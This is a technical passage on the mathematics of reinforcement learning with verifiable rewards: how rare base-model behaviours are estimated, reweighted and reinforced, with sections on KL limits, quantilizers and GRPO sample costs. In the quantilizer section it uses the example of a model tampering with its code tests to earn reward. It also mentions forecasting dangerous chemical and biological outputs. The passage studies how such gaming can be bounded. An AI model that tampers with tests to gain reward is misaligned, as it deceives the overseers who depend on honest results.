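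An evaluation with 8,192 samples has an 8% chance of finding a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 per output. The chance that the behaviour appears during training also depends on how many prompts allow it. If it is the solution to one particular question, and training samples 16 rollouts for that question on ten occasions, the chance is about 0.16%. But if it is a general habit, such as checking a result by substitution, and it appears at the same rate on every prompt, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would contain about 53 instances even if training never made it more common.

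### What is arbitrary about the threshold

The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once rises smoothly with its probability, so $\epsilon$ does not mark a sharp threshold. In a set of $n$ samples, a behaviour with probability $0.01/n$ appears 1% of the time, and one with probability $1/n$ appears 63% of the time. One with probability $10/n$ is missing from about one in 22,000 such sets. Any cutoff in this range is a convention, as is the choice of 95% confidence. Qu admits to having no principled way to choose the cutoffs and calls them "reporting parameters", which researchers should fix before training and then vary to see whether their conclusions hold.

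The budget, the decoding method, the prompts and the set of outputs that counts as the behaviour together determine where the range of reasonable values for $\epsilon$ lies. The range covers three orders of magnitude, which is narrow compared with the spread of probabilities at issue. Any reasonable $\epsilon$ puts a behaviour with a probability of $10^{-30}$ out of reach of a training run and one with a probability of 1% within reach of 8,192 samples. The dispute over $\epsilon$ therefore affects only behaviours near the edge of the budget. Wu and colleagues avoid it by proving a result for strict reweighting that holds for every $\epsilon$.

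The budget depends on the researcher or developer. If sampling becomes ten times cheaper, behaviours that are ten times rarer enter a model's effective support, even though the model hasn't changed. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by reporting the success probability with a confidence interval, instead of classifying questions as inside or outside the support. Qu similarly suggests, as future work, replacing the categories with a continuous model of training outcomes.

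### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating probabilities far below one in $n$, where $n$ plain samples almost always miss the output.

One is *importance sampling*. A researcher samples from a different distribution $m$, under which the behaviour is common, and corrects for the difference by weighting each sample. For a behaviour $B$,

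$$q(B\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{m(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in B\}\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Take the six-choice behaviour again, and let $m$ raise each one-in-ten choice to one half. The behaviour then appears in one sample out of 64. Each appearance gets a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^6=0.000064$, and multiplying the two gives back one in a million. With 10,000 samples, the typical error of this estimate is 8%. Plain sampling would need about 160 million samples to be as accurate. The saving depends on knowing which six choices matter.

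The other method is *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. Wu and Hilton's main version uses the vector that determines the final token scores. It splits each sampled vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent and combines every first part with every second part. It can build about 4.3 billion artificial vectors this way from 65,536 sampled ones, and it counts how many would produce the rare output, so it can make an estimate without finding a real example.

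Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, so the only randomness was in the inputs, which were drawn from one of eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make the model output a given token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method then had 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The score depended on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so mistaking $10^{-100}$ for $10^{-10}$ counted as a large error.

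Importance sampling performed best. Adjusting the frequency of each input token separately worked better on the smaller models, and searching through whole inputs worked better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. The main extrapolation method came next. A simpler extrapolation method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat using the same constant estimate for every token.

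Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce a given output, and sometimes that is impossible. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string of bits, but it is easy to estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random.

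These experiments are a long way from RLVR because they cover single tokens, while the behaviours at issue in RLVR run to thousands of randomly sampled tokens. Samples from a trained model are hard to use for estimating how common its behaviour was under the base model, even though the trained model produces the behaviour often and both models' probabilities are available. Each sample has to be weighted by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model, and this ratio can be tiny for long solutions. On the three competition problems that only the trained model solved, the first version of Wu and colleagues' paper gives the trained model's solutions a perplexity of 1.32 under the trained model and 1.52 under the base. That difference of about 0.14 nats per token adds up to a weight of about $e^{-940}$ over 6,678 tokens, the trained model's average on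 that benchmark. The true average weight may be far higher, because it can depend on a few rare solutions with much larger weights, but a feasible sample is unlikely to contain them.

More advanced methods work on partly written outputs. Wu and Hilton point to twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial outputs in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and copies the rest. It can estimate the total probability of all outputs that meet some condition, which is the quantity needed to measure effective support.

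Jones and colleagues build on Wu and Hilton's work but forecast across queries. For each query, they take the probability $p$ that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then ask how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many thousands of queries when they have tested only a few hundred. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the fraction $S$ of queries above a given score should follow

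$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to $S=1/n$, which gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

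The same approach could help predict whether a training run will find any prompts on which the base model succeeds, as happened with Qu's six prompts out of 2,000. But it needs a probability for each prompt. The network directly gives the probability of a specific sentence, whereas the researcher has to sample to estimate the probability of solving a mathematics problem in any wording. If every sample fails, there is no score to fit the line to.

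## How far reweighting by reward can move probability

In the weak sense, reweighting covers any change between distributions with the same exact support. The strict sense is much narrower. It multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that depends only on the output's reward, then rescales everything to sum to one. With the usual exponential factor, the new policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}\,q(y\mid x)$$

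where $R$ is the reward and β sets the strength of the change. Dividing by $Z$, the sum of $e^{\beta R}q$ over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the result is the base model. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues described RLVR in these terms, as a conservative update that keeps the relative probabilities of correct outputs.

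### Where the formula comes from

The tilted distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. To see this, take any policy π and work out its KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$. The logarithm of $\pi_\beta$ is $\log q+\beta R-\log Z$, so

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]+\log Z$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\frac{1}{\beta}\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\Big)$$

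The left side is the objective. On the right, $\log Z$ doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest only at $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

This result describes the best of all possible distributions, which a network may be unable to represent and an optimiser may never reach. It also holds only with a penalty. Without one, every policy that is always right earns the maximum reward, including a policy that repeats one memorised solution, so the objective doesn't favour any of them over the others.

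As β grows without limit, the tilted distribution approaches the base model restricted to its correct outputs. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues used this limit to argue that RLVR stays anchored to the base model even when developers drop the penalty. But the limit describes the exact optimum as the penalty shrinks towards zero. With no penalty, the optimiser and the starting point determine which of the always-correct policies training approaches.

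### The tilt as Bayesian inference

If a judge accepts every correct sample from the base model and accepts each wrong one with probability $e^{-\beta}$, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that an accepted sample is $y$ is exactly $\pi_\beta(y\mid x)$. The base model is the prior, the judge's acceptance is the evidence, and the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$ is the posterior. Maximising the penalised objective is therefore a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the distribution closest to it.

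Using the judge to filter samples also produces strictly reweighted outputs, without any training. For the behaviour with a base probability of one in a million to make up half of the accepted outputs, the judge can accept only about one in a million wrong outputs. It then accepts an average of two outputs per million samples, one right and one wrong. A model trained to the same distribution would need one sample for each output that takes the filter an average of 500,000. If RLVR were strict reweighting, this saving in samples would be its whole contribution.

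Supporters of the Bayesian reading say it explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Maximizing expected reward alone does not ensure that a model stays fluent or varied, whereas a posterior inherits both qualities from the prior. The reading also separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, so a developer could use filtering to test the target before paying for training.

Critics reply that a model making decisions should usually pick the best output, and that developers who want variety can reward it directly. They see the penalty as a practical way to keep the model exploring and to stop it from changing too fast for an imperfect reward to remain accurate. Small, clipped updates can partly serve the same purposes. Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. A flawed reward is a good Bayesian reason to retain some of the prior. A mathematics checker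 is fairly reliable about the final answer but does not assess the reasoning, so both sides can cite RLVR as support.

The reading also needs to change for models that use tools or talk to people. Suppose a model bets on a coin, a program flips the coin, and the model earns a reward if the bet was right. Filtering the transcripts for success leaves only those in which the coin matched the bet. No policy could produce that distribution, because training can change the model's bets but not how the coin lands.

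### From one in a million to one half

With a yes-or-no reward, the tilt has a simple form. Let $c$ be the base model's total probability of a correct output and $s$ the probability after reweighting. Then $Z=1-c+e^\beta c$, and the odds of success are

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=e^{\beta}\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Reweighting multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$. If $c$ is one in a million, the odds start at 1 to 999,999. Making them even takes β = ln 999,999, or about 13.8. The KL divergence between the new policy and the base depends only on the two success probabilities:

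$$\text{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,q)=s\log\frac{s}{c}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-c}$$

For $s$ = ½ the first term is about 6.56 and the second about −0.35, which gives 6.2 nats.

| β | Probability of the behaviour | KL divergence from the base, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 12 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18.4 | 99% | 13.6 |
| 20.7 | 99.9% | 13.8 |

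Wu and colleagues prove that no other policy reaches the same success rate with a smaller KL divergence, so 6.2 nats is the minimum for any training method that makes this behaviour half of all outputs. As the success rate approaches 1, the minimum divergence approaches $-\ln c$, which is 13.8 nats here. This limit rises by only 2.3 nats for each further factor of ten in the behaviour's rarity. Making a behaviour with a base probability of $10^{-30}$ nearly certain requires about 69 nats, only five times as much as for the one-in-a-million behaviour, even though it is $10^{24}$ times rarer. Over an output of 10,000 tokens, 69 nats averages less than 0.01 nats per token.

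Penalties used in practice can allow far larger changes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000 and would multiply the odds of success by about $10^{434}$. The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model. Even so, a penalty this small would hardly restrain the optimal policy for any behaviour that a pretrained model might plausibly learn.

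Strict reweighting could turn an untrained network into one that solves a problem. If only the 100-token solution with a probability of $10^{-500}$ were rewarded, it would become almost certain at a β of 1,200. The KL divergence would be about 1,151 nats. Real training can't do this because it must sample the solution before it can reinforce it, while the formula counts the reward of every output, sampled or not.

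### What strict reweighting keeps

Although strict reweighting can raise a rare behaviour almost without limit, it has no freedom in how it distributes probability among outputs with the same reward. They all get the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{q(y_1\mid x)}{q(y_2\mid x)}\qquad\text{if } R(x,y_1)=R(x,y_2)$$

In the geometry example, the base model solves the question with coordinates 20% of the time and with a classical proof once in a million attempts. Strict reweighting by correctness can make the model right every time, but only about five in a million of its answers would be classical proofs. If a trained model gives the classical proof half the time, either the reward favoured such proofs or the training did something other than strict reweighting.

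An untrained network is a more extreme case. Reweighting it towards outputs with the right final answer will make it answer correctly, but almost all its outputs will be random tokens followed by that answer. Under strict reweighting, the base model therefore determines *how* the trained model succeeds, even if the base model almost never succeeded. This claim is much stronger than one about exact support, and evidence can count against it.

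Output length gives one such test. If training only reweights by correctness, the correct answers to each question keep their average length, and so do the wrong ones. The overall average then changes only with the mix of right and wrong answers, so it can rise by at most the gain in accuracy times the maximum output length. Wu and colleagues report figures for Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, an RLVR method. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 80.8%. With their length limit of 32,768 tokens, strict reweighting could have added at most about 1,600 tokens to the average answer, but the average rose by about 2,800, from 585 to 3,386.

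These figures come from truncated sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so they don't describe the models' unmodified distributions. A reward that depended on length would need a different calculation. But reweighting by correctness alone can't turn the first set of sampled answers into the second.

Strict reweighting also cannot lower pass@k on any question at any $k$, so it cannot lower a benchmark's average either. Because $e^\beta$ is at least 1, $s$ is at least as large as $c$, and $1-(1-s)^k$ never falls as $s$ rises. This is the proof behind the revised paper's result. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, a β of 5 raises pass@1000 from 0.1% to about 14%.

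The proof assumes direct sampling from the two policies, and its result can fail when sampling is truncated. Suppose a developer always takes the most likely token, which is top-k sampling with $k$ = 1. The base model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has a 60% chance of picking a correct token and a 40% chance of picking a wrong one. After B, a thousand correct tokens share a probability of 95%, and a single wrong token has 5%. Under this decoding method, the base model always picks A and then the correct token, so it is always right.

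Strict reweighting with β = 3 raises the success rate under direct sampling from 74% to 98%, but it also makes B slightly more likely than A. After B, the wrong token's probability has dropped to about 0.3%, which is still higher than the 0.1% for each of the thousand correct tokens. Greedy decoding now picks B and then the wrong token, so the reweighted model always fails under it. A fall in measured performance therefore rules out strict reweighting only if the researcher sampled without truncation and at a temperature of 1.

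### Two theorems from 2025

The first version of the paper by Wu and colleagues contained two theorems that would make RLVR more conservative than the odds formula suggests. One is a bound on correct outputs that are very unlikely under the base model. It considers an update that mixes a reward-weighted version of the current policy with an exploration distribution, which gets a weight of γ. If the current policy is within a KL divergence of δ from the base and τ is the cutoff for a low probability, then the updated policy gives any such output $y'$ a probability of at most

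$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,e^{\beta}\big(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\big)$$

The paper concluded that this probability stays negligible unless γ or τ is large. But with no exploration, a β of 1, a δ of only 0.01 and a negligible τ, the bound is $e\times\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 38%. With the same β, the bound falls below the paper's suggested threshold of $10^{-4}$ only if δ is smaller than $7\times10^{-10}$.

The bound is loose, and a direct calculation gives a lower figure, though not a negligible one. A policy within 0.01 nats of the base can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to about 0.16%. If only that output earns a reward, an update with a β of 1 then raises its probability to about 0.43%, more than forty times the threshold. The theorem's assumptions therefore allow an output to move from far below the threshold to well above it.

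The other theorem was that any RLVR update lowers the entropy of the output distribution unless every output has the same reward. The revised paper includes a counterexample in which a base model gives a wrong output with probability 0.9 and a right one with probability 0.1. With β = ln 9, strict reweighting makes them equally likely, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Starting from equal probabilities, the same reweighting gives the wrong output a probability of 0.1 and the right one 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats.

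In general, the entropy of the outputs has three parts:

$$H=H_{\text{right or wrong}}+s\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-s)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The entropy of a model's outputs has three parts: uncertainty about whether the output is correct, variety among correct outputs, and variety among wrong ones. Strict reweighting does not change the variety within either group. Entropy can therefore rise when success starts out rare, or when correct outputs are more varied than wrong ones. For example, a model that nearly always gives the same refusal has very low entropy, and rewarding a variety of useful answers would raise it.

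Falling entropy may still be common in practice. Wu and colleagues compared five trained models with their base models on five mathematics benchmarks, and the entropy of the final answers fell in all 25 comparisons. A fall is unsurprising when a problem has one right answer that the base model often found. But the average entropy of next-token distributions rose in two of the five models.

### Limits on KL divergence and on the density ratio

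Two constraints limit how common a behaviour can become, whereas preserving exact support does not. A limit on KL divergence restricts the *average* log density ratio under the trained policy. A cap on the density ratio restricts every output separately. If $\pi(y\mid x)\le M\,q(y\mid x)$ for all $y$, summing over the outputs in any behaviour shows that it becomes at most $M$ times as likely.

A cap of $M$ also keeps the KL divergence to at most $\log M$, since the KL divergence is the average log ratio and an average can't exceed the maximum. A KL limit doesn't cap the ratio, because a policy can keep its average log ratio low while giving a few rare outputs enormous ratios. The table compares the highest probability a behaviour can reach under a cap of 100 and under a KL limit of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

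| Base probability of the behaviour | Highest under a cap of 100 | Highest under a KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| One in a trillion | One in ten billion | 18% |

The rarer the behaviour, the less protection the KL limit gives compared with the cap. If a behaviour's base probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the highest probability it can reach under the KL limit falls only by about half.

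If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $Z$ is at least 1, so the exact tilt makes no output more than $e^\beta$ times as likely. This limit is 2.7 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 13.8, the value needed to bring a one-in-a-million behaviour to one half. A network that has the same KL divergence as the tilted distribution but does not match it may exceed this limit.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule that caps how much an action's probability can increase. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the motivating example of a system told to win money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Instead of choosing the best-scoring action, Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction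 $f$, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of the cap. Actions above the cutoff have a total base probability of at most $f$, and the quantilizer gives each of them its base probability divided by $f$. The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. Because the actions at or above the cutoff have a total base probability of at least $f$, this remainder is also no more than that action's base probability divided by $f$. All other actions get zero. So for every action $y$,

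$$\pi(y)\le\frac{q(y)}{f}$$

Now let $C(y)\ge0$ be a cost that the score leaves out. Its expected value obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,C(y)\le\frac{1}{f}\sum_y q(y)\,C(y)=\frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_q[C]$$

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the base distribution makes any output at most 100 times as likely. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Suppose a base model tampers with the tests for its code in one output in a million, and tampering earns full reward. The 1% quantilizer would tamper in at most one output in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the base model, 4.6 nats, could tamper in 38% of outputs.

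A guarantee of this form requires a cap on how much a policy can multiply the probability of any output. If a policy makes some output 1,000 times as likely, and all the hidden cost lies in that output, the expected cost rises 1,000-fold. Among policies with a cap of $1/f$, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected score, because it puts as much probability as the cap allows on the best outputs.

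The same cap also limits good behaviours. With a cap of 100, a correct solution that starts at one in a million can reach at most one in 10,000. Making it half of all outputs requires a cap of 500,000, which would let any equally rare unwanted behaviour become as common if the reward favoured it. Capping each token instead wouldn't help, because the factors multiply across tokens. Even a cap of nine per token would let the six-choice behaviour become common.

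The guarantee also requires an acceptable base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected scores. Carey adds that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the score can *underestimate* an action. Without that limit, the base distribution could have a tolerable average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. The quantilizer might then discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

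Carey also tested the idea in three simulated tasks with flawed scores, by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. One task was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. In all three tasks, these approximate quantilizers did better on the intended goal than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the flawed score. They did clearly better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, and only with the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than that network in the pinball game, even though it was the one task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because they learned from a finite sample of the base distribution and only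 approximated the quantilizer.

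## Finding and reinforcing rare behaviours with a limited number of samples

An RLVR run has to sample a rare behaviour before reinforcing it, and then needs a series of updates to make it common, whereas the tilt acts on every output at once.

Suppose a run samples 8,192 rollouts at each step, in 512 groups of 16, and the one-in-a-million behaviour can appear on any prompt. If nothing else changes its probability, the first success takes a million rollouts on average, or about 122 steps, with a 5% chance of taking more than 365 steps. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, the average would be about 1,950 of the run's 10,400 steps. A behaviour with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would take an average of 122 million steps to appear, even at 8,192 rollouts per step.

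If only one question allows the behaviour, a run that samples 16 rollouts per visit would have to visit that question about 62,500 times on average before the first success.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

A GRPO group in which every rollout fails adds nothing to the update, because each reward equals the group's mean. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce them. In the run with 8,192 rollouts per step, 99.2% of the steps contain no success. In those steps, a KL penalty or a reward for formatting can still change the model, but the correctness reward produces the same update as if success were impossible.

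The signal vanishes because GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group. A method that gave each failure a fixed negative weight would move probability from the sampled failures to all other outputs, in proportion to their current probabilities. If one wrong answer has 90% of the probability and training removes it, everything else becomes ten times as likely, including a one-in-a-million success. The gain is much smaller when the wrong answers are varied. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which penalising failures alone improved pass@k at every $k$, while reinforcing successes alone reduced variety.

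A group can also produce an update and still miss the rare behaviour. Let $s$ be the probability of any correct output, $\rho$ the probability of a rare kind of correct output, and $G$ the group size. Plyusov and colleagues show that a group has mixed rewards but contains none of the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\rho)^G-(s-\rho)^G-(1-s)^G$$

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two terms remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong, which produce no update. If $s$ is 20% and $\rho$ is 1%, the result is 30% for groups of 2, 82% for groups of 16 and 8% for groups of 256. It is lower for the smallest and largest groups because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually contain the rare kind. In the geometry example, where the classical proof has a probability of one in a million, 97% of groups of 16 would reinforce only the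 solutions that use coordinates.

Reinforcing the sampled solutions can do harm, because some of the probability they gain is taken from unsampled ones. Plyusov and colleagues prove that unsampled correct outputs can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct output rises. In their simulation, 10,000 of 128,000 possible outputs were correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of it ended up on a small subset of the correct outputs.

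They also trained a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different group sizes and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 falls and then partly recovers, as the formula suggests. But the result comes from one model at five group sizes, and the theory doesn't predict where the low point should be.

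### How many updates a rare behaviour needs

Suppose now that sampling is no obstacle, because the optimiser has exact gradients, averaged over all possible outputs. In the simplest case there are only two outputs, a right one with reward 1 and probability $p$, and a wrong one with reward 0. Each has its own softmax score. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact policy-gradient update for this kind of policy. With a step size of 1, the score of output $a$ changes by

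$$\Delta\theta_a=\pi(a)\,(r_a-p)$$

since $p$ is also the expected reward. The right output's score rises by $p(1-p)$ and the wrong one's falls by the same amount. The log-odds of success are the difference between the two scores, so they grow by $2p(1-p)$ per step. If the steps are treated as continuous time, the probability itself changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\times 2p(1-p)=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

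While $p$ is small, $1/p$ therefore falls by about 2 per step. It starts at a million, so it takes about 500,000 steps to come down to 2, where the right output makes up half of all samples. Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ gives the full answer:

$$T=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]\approx\frac{1}{2p_0}$$

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for right-or-wrong rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The log-odds then grow by $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per step, and the same integration gives

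$$T=\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0}}$$

The natural gradient is a version of the policy gradient that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output distribution. Wang and colleagues derive it for a softmax over whole responses. Without a KL penalty, it raises every right output's score by the same amount relative to every wrong output's, however rare the right output is. With a step size of 1, the log-odds of producing a right output grow by 1 per step, so the probability of producing one rises from $p_0$ to one half in $T=\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$ steps.

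| Update | Steps to reach one half | From one in a thousand | From one in a million | From one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $1/(2p_0)$ | 500 | 500,000 | 500 billion |
| Divided by standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Natural gradient | $\ln(1/p_0)$ | 7 | 14 | 28 |

The plain gradient is slow because a rare success contributes little to the average that forms the gradient, and because a given rise in log-odds adds little to a small probability. Dividing by the standard deviation partly corrects the first problem, and the natural gradient removes it. After $t$ natural-gradient steps of size 1, the policy is exactly the tilt with β = $t$, which is why the 14 steps match the β of 13.8 that raises a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of one half.

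Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain the differences by showing that common algorithms maximise different functions of the success probability $p$. The plain gradient maximises $p$, while an idealised form of GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is much steeper near zero. Each function increases with $p$, so for a single question they all reach their maximum at the same point. With several questions, the choice of function also determines how much weight the hard ones get. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$.

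The two-output result is consistent with the general theorems of Mei and colleagues, who prove that the length of the gradient is at least the best action's probability times the shortfall in expected reward. With two outputs, that minimum is $p(1-p)$ and the actual length is $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)$. They also prove that with a step size of 2/5, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most $5/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had. If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million, this bound guarantees a success rate of one half only after $10^{13}$ steps, while the two-output formula gives 1.25 million steps at the same step size. The bound is looser because it covers any number of actions and any rewards between 0 and 1.

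Intermediate rewards can make training much slower than 1/(2p). When a mediocre output has nearly all the probability and some worse outputs remain, its reward is above average, so its score keeps rising. Meanwhile, the best output gets only tiny updates because its probability is tiny. According to *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), escaping this position can take exponential time even with exact gradients. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems with many states in which escape takes even longer than exponential time. With right-or-wrong rewards, there are no mediocre outputs, and the total probability of success never falls under the exact gradient.

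### Why the fast laws don't remove the cost of sampling

The two-output model also treats the behaviour as a single output. If $n$ equally likely right outputs share the probability $p$ and $K$ equally likely wrong ones share the rest, the plain gradient's speed changes by a factor of

$$\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac1K\right)$$

With a thousand of each, training takes a thousand times as long. Real solutions can be worded in far more than a thousand ways, so training depends on the network sharing parameters among the wordings. The natural gradient avoids this slowdown because it raises all the right outputs equally.

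Assuming exact gradients is a more serious idealisation. The 1,000-step figure for GRPO requires knowing the standard deviation of a one-in-a-million event, which a group of 16 samples is too small to estimate. The formulas of Davis and Recht imply that, for very small $p$, the average GRPO update with groups of $G$ samples is only $\sqrt{G-1}$ times the plain update. That factor is 3.87 for groups of 16, whereas exact standardisation would give 1,000.

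With one group of 16 samples per step in the two-output model, the first success takes 62,500 steps on average. Reinforcing it raises the log-odds of the behaviour by about 0.48, making the behaviour 1.6 times as likely. The next success then takes about 38,500 steps, the one after that about 24,000, and so on. The waits add up to roughly 163,000 steps, or 2.6 million rollouts. A larger step size would shorten every wait except the first.

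The natural gradient has the opposite problem. The sampled version that Wang and colleagues analyse weights each success in inverse proportion to its probability. In the run with 8,192 rollouts per step, the optimiser would go about 122 steps without any reward and then raise the log-odds by 122 in one update, nearly nine times the increase needed to reach a probability of one half. The log-odds still rise by 1 per step on average, as the law requires, but the 14-step figure no longer describes a real run.

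In the version of rejection sampling that Davis and Recht describe, the model keeps sampling until it finds a fixed number of correct answers, and the developer then fine-tunes it on them. This is gradient ascent on $\log p$, where $p$ is the success probability. In the two-output model, each early update multiplies $p$ by about 7.4, and seven updates are enough. But if each update uses one correct answer, the first takes a million samples on average and all seven take about 1.16 million. So methods whose step counts differ by a factor of thousands all need at least about a million samples in this model.

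### What theory requires of the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general version of this limit. They measure the base model's *coverage* by the largest density ratio between the best KL-penalised policy and the base model:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with enough parameters, they show that there are problems on which any algorithm that learns by sampling needs on the order of

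$$\min\{C,\;e^{\beta}\}$$

samples, unless it asks for the rewards of a large share of all possible responses. If the one-in-a-million behaviour is a single output and β is 13.8, $C$ is about 500,000.

In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and the learner has to find it. The learner can sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about $C$ samples, or search for parameter settings that make it common, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This is a worst case, in which the learner can infer little from other responses about where the good one is. Real problems may be easier.

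Poor coverage raises the number of samples needed, but not the number of rewards. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs few rewards even when it needs many samples, because it asks for rewards mainly on pairs that differ from those it has already scored. This is valuable when people or slow proof checkers provide the rewards, but less so in RLVR, where comparing a final number with the known answer takes almost no time.

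They also show that coverage of single tokens can sometimes replace coverage of whole outputs. This requires that the learner can return to a partly written output and try different continuations, and that the best policy has a suitably simple form. A learner that could tell after each choice whether it was right would need about 60 attempts on average to find the six-choice behaviour, instead of a million. If the behaviour depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, exploring token by token doesn't help.

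A single maximum is a crude measure, because one badly covered output can determine it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a *coverage profile*, which is the fraction of a target policy's outputs that are at least $N$ times as likely under the target as under the model:

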